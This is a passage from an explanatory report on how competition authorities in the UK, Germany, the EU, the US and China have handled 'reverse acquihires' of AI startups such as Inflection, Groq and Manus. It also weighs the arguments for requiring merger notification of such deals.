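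UK law defines a merger by what happens to "enterprises", meaning all or part of the activities of a business. An enterprise does not have to be a company. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", meaning equipment or workers that a buyer could have obtained separately on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring, and whether Inflection's work continued inside Microsoft.

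Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Each employee who joined had resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer, no minimum number had to accept, and some stayed or went elsewhere. It said the license merely protected the new hires from lawsuits. Inflection still owned its technology and its chatbot, Pi, and could license both to anyone. Microsoft also said it had not wanted to buy the whole company, because it already had a chatbot.

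The CMA gave less weight to the individual contracts than to what had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft got almost the entire team, with its shared projects, know-how and ways of working, and the team went on developing AI products for consumers. The legal waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made the job offers, so the 70 people were hardly making separate decisions. The license strengthened the case, but the CMA held that the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own, because models quickly become obsolete without people to develop them.

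This reasoning is convincing for Inflection, where one buyer hired nearly all the staff at once. It would be much harder to apply to Thinking Machines Lab, whose departing staff went to two rivals over several months.

The deal also had to be large enough. Inflection's UK revenue was too low, so the CMA used an alternative test. This test requires that the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product and that the merger increase that share. The CMA measured share by counting visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of those visits, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points.

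The CMA reached that share by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it influence over the company. A buyer without such a partner might have fallen below 25%. Since January 2025, however, the CMA has had another test that doesn't require the two businesses to overlap. It covers a buyer with at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the target has some connection to the UK.

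### Why the UK cleared the deal

The CMA established that it could review the deal, but found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. Pi had a very small share of chatbot visits and, unlike many rivals, had not managed to increase or retain its users. Inflection promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors did not regard this as much of a threat and could easily copy Pi's features. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA asked had found anything that made its models more attractive than rival ones.

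The clearance fits Mustafa Suleyman's account of the competition from free chatbots. It also points to a general limit on merger control. Founders are most likely to accept a deal when their startup is struggling, which is also when authorities find it hardest to object to losing the startup. Windsurf and Groq would be more difficult cases, because OpenAI had wanted to buy Windsurf and Groq's chips competed directly with Nvidia's.

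The CMA announced its decision on September 4, 2024, more than five months after Microsoft had announced the deal. UK law gives the CMA only four months to act once a completed merger becomes public. It had longer here because Microsoft agreed to an extension and the four-month period was paused for about five weeks after the parties failed to comply with demands for information. The US agencies have no comparable deadline.

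### Germany and the European Commission

Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal. EU merger law lets member states refer deals that are too small for the Commission to examine automatically. But on September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Two weeks later, the European Commission (2024) announced that all seven countries had withdrawn their requests, and it dropped the matter.

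That left Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, to decide for itself. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) says the authority examined the contracts and concluded that Microsoft had carried out a de facto takeover. Like the CMA, it treated the staff and the rights to the technology as one transaction.

Germany can review a purchase of a startup with almost no revenue if the price exceeds €400 million, as it did in Microsoft's deal with Inflection. But the startup must also have substantial operations in Germany, and the authority thought Inflection's Pi had too few users there. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) says the authority presumably used Inflection's entire revenue when it applied the ordinary revenue test, because the staff and agreements made up all of the company's competitive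 potential.

The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed two changes, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. One would lower the price threshold to €300 million, which would have made no difference to Inflection. The other would count a company's future operations in Germany. That would suit AI labs better, because a buyer may want a team before its product has reached many countries. But it would also make it harder for companies to predict which deals they had to report.

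In August 2025 the outgoing head of the European Commission's antitrust department said the Commission was encouraging member states to refer acquihires that fall below the EU thresholds, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*. Since the Illumina ruling, the Commission can take such a referral only if at least one member state has jurisdiction over the deal. Some, including Italy and Denmark, can call in deals below their own usual thresholds.

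The Commission can also learn of deals through the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Companies designated as "gatekeepers" must report acquisitions of any size, including acquihires, according to McKee and Alhorr. The gatekeepers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Nvidia was not one when it made its deal with Groq, the largest reverse acquihire so far, so the rule would not have covered that deal.

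### The US inquiries since 2024

Besides the FTC's review of the Covariant complaint, US agencies have looked into at least four of these deals, but they are not known to have brought a case over any of them. The senators' letter lists the first three inquiries in the table below, and Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) describes the fourth.

| Deal | Agency | Inquiry |
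|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | FTC | Investigation reported in June 2024 |
| Amazon and Adept | FTC | Informal inquiry reported in July 2024 |
| Google and Character.AI | Justice Department | Investigation reported in May 2025 |
| Nvidia and Groq | Justice Department | Opened soon after the deal in December 2025 |

Officials became much more outspoken in 2026. On January 15, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the agency could examine deals that nobody had filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In an interview Bloomberg published the next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to look closely at acquihires. He ruled out a single rule for all of them but said the FTC might publish guidance, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *AI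 Acquihires Under Fire*. WilmerHale quotes him as expecting to decide on guidance "in the coming months".

On February 4, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq. They called the deals de facto mergers and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked Nvidia for the terms of the Groq deal, which they said would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets". This overstated the deal, because Groq kept its data centers.

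*FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on March 26 the FTC's top antitrust official said reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting. The remark suggests how the FTC would argue a case under the rule against avoidance devices. However, "solely" is too strong, since Apple used the structure even for Huxe, which had already shut down.

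The investigation into Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most advanced step known. On September 9, Reuters relayed a New York Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and was examining whether the company had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department could fine Nvidia if it finds that the company mishandled the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and promoting innovation, but that does not explain why it chose a license.

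### Could a new rule require notification?

The agencies may try to change the HSR rules so that companies have to report these deals. McDermott's *US M&A activity* reports that a federal court in Texas struck down a longer HSR form in February 2026, and that an appeals court refused in March to put the ruling on hold. The agencies then asked for public comments on the form and mentioned acquihires that companies may structure to avoid reporting. A new form alone would not require companies to report deals that the HSR Act does not cover, so the agencies would need to redefine what counts as an acquisition.

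McKee and Alhorr report that the director of the FTC's competition bureau has publicly suggested classifying people as assets. Quillian objected that under the Clayton Act, labor is not a commodity. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Congress wrote that section mainly to protect labor unions from antitrust suits. His stronger objection is that the FTC also wants workers to be able to change jobs freely, and a rule that delayed their moves would work against that.

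Such a rule would also need limits. Meta's disputed offer to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, about 11 times the HSR threshold. If pay counted as the price of an asset, Meta might have had to notify the government before hiring one person. A more workable rule would apply only when a buyer hires a large part of a startup's technical staff and gets a license or a waiver from it. This would cover the Inflection and Groq deals without affecting ordinary recruitment.

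### What would undoing a deal involve?

A court could not make the engineers return to the startup, but it could end the license, release the engineers from terms that make them forfeit unvested stock if they leave the buyer, and require the buyer to give notice of any similar deal in future. These measures could restore the startup only if its former staff wanted to return and somebody was willing to fund it.

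Competition on the Merits argues that reverse acquihires are easier to undo than mergers because the companies have not combined factories or other physical assets. But for an AI lab, the people are the hardest part to separate. The engineers Nvidia hired from Groq, for example, have had most of a year to share what they know.

According to the newsletter, an agency can also ask a court for an emergency order before a deal closes. To do that, it has to know about the deal before the staff move, so advance notification matters even though the Clayton Act applies without it. The HSR Act's usual first waiting period is 30 days, which would at least give the agency time to read the contracts before anyone changed jobs.

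### The case for intervening

The main argument for intervention is that a reverse acquihire can remove a future rival just as a merger can. According to an article from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the Clayton Act has always covered the effects a deal may have on future competition. A startup with a small market share may still matter because of what it could become.

The startup's survival does not fully answer this concern. Fridman (2026), in the University of Chicago Law Review, notes that a well-funded company with millions of users can usually survive losing a founder, but Inflection lost about 70 people. Torys also says the companies left behind are often hollowed out. One investor compared Scale AI to a "gutted fish", according to a Business Insider report that the senators cite. Groq is a counterexample because it recovered, though it is less of a rival to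 Nvidia than it was.

Competition authorities may also miss the problem because of how the law classifies hiring. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that antitrust law usually treats an employer as a buyer of labor and presumes that hiring is harmless. But a company that hires a competitor's whole team may be absorbing the competitor. The CMA avoided this mistake in its decision by considering what the team could do together.

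Some supporters of intervention also worry that researchers will have fewer independent employers to choose from if large companies keep absorbing startups' teams. Laura-Lucia Richter of Google, one of the main buyers, told the panel that this worry is hard to reconcile with complaints about how much AI researchers earn. Her point is fair for the people being hired, but enormous offers to a few stars are weak evidence of everyone else's bargaining power.

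### The case against

Opponents argue that existing law is enough and that tighter rules would discourage people from starting companies. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* describes a recurring pattern of regulators rushing to respond to each new kind of deal. Richter argued that many of the startups could not have competed alone. That claim fits Inflection and Adept. Richter also argued that the startups that could compete were free to continue because the licenses were non-exclusive, but this argument is weaker when almost nobody is left to continue the work.

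Christopher Stanton, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered evidence against the worry that buyers hoard talent. Employees who join through acquihires are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than people the buyer hired directly. This suggests that hoarding does not last, but buyers may still attempt it, since a company that hired people it could not use well would expect many of them to leave. Keeping those people from a rival for a year may also be enough to weaken it in a field that moves this fast.

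The argument about blocked exits depends on what a startup's next-best buyer would pay. Suppose a new startup has a 20% chance of receiving a $1 billion offer from the market leader, and that another company would then pay $700 million. Blocking the leader lowers the startup's expected value by $60 million, not the full $200 million. Some of the leader's extra $300 million may reflect better use of the technology, and blocking the deal would lose that benefit. But some of it may be what the leader would pay to avoid a competitor, and merger law exists to prevent acquisitions made for that purpose. If there is no second buyer, blocking the leader lowers the startup's expected value by much more.

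Meador made a related argument in March, saying that public offerings and sales to companies that do not lead the market can raise fewer concerns, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. He added that a permissive policy has drawbacks too, because investors will fund inventions that appeal to dominant companies rather than ones that might displace them. His argument is partly supported by the case of Windsurf, which both OpenAI and Cognition were willing to buy. Adept fits his argument less well, because the other companies it reportedly approached were Meta and Microsoft.

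On balance, the case for requiring notice is stronger than the case for blocking more deals. A short wait would do little harm to a sound deal and would let the agencies act before the startup lost its staff. It is much harder to judge which startups would have become important rivals, and the CMA's analysis of Inflection suggests that an authority that looks closely will often clear the deal.

### Safety, and China's intervention over Manus

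None of these tests measures whether a deal makes AI safer or more dangerous. The CMA's decision mentions safety only as one of several ways to measure a model's performance, along with response time and ease of use. A competition authority might take safety into account if customers chose between products because of it, but it would have no reason to ask what happened to Inflection's safety team.

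Governments can also stop a sale on grounds other than competition. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus develops AI agents, and its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. In April the government office that screens foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

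Manus's founders had agreed to sell, but China overrode their decision without having to show any harm to competition. It was able to do so even though the company had moved its headquarters abroad. A reverse acquihire might not have prevented China from intervening either, because China also restricts technology exports, and licensing technology can count as exporting it.
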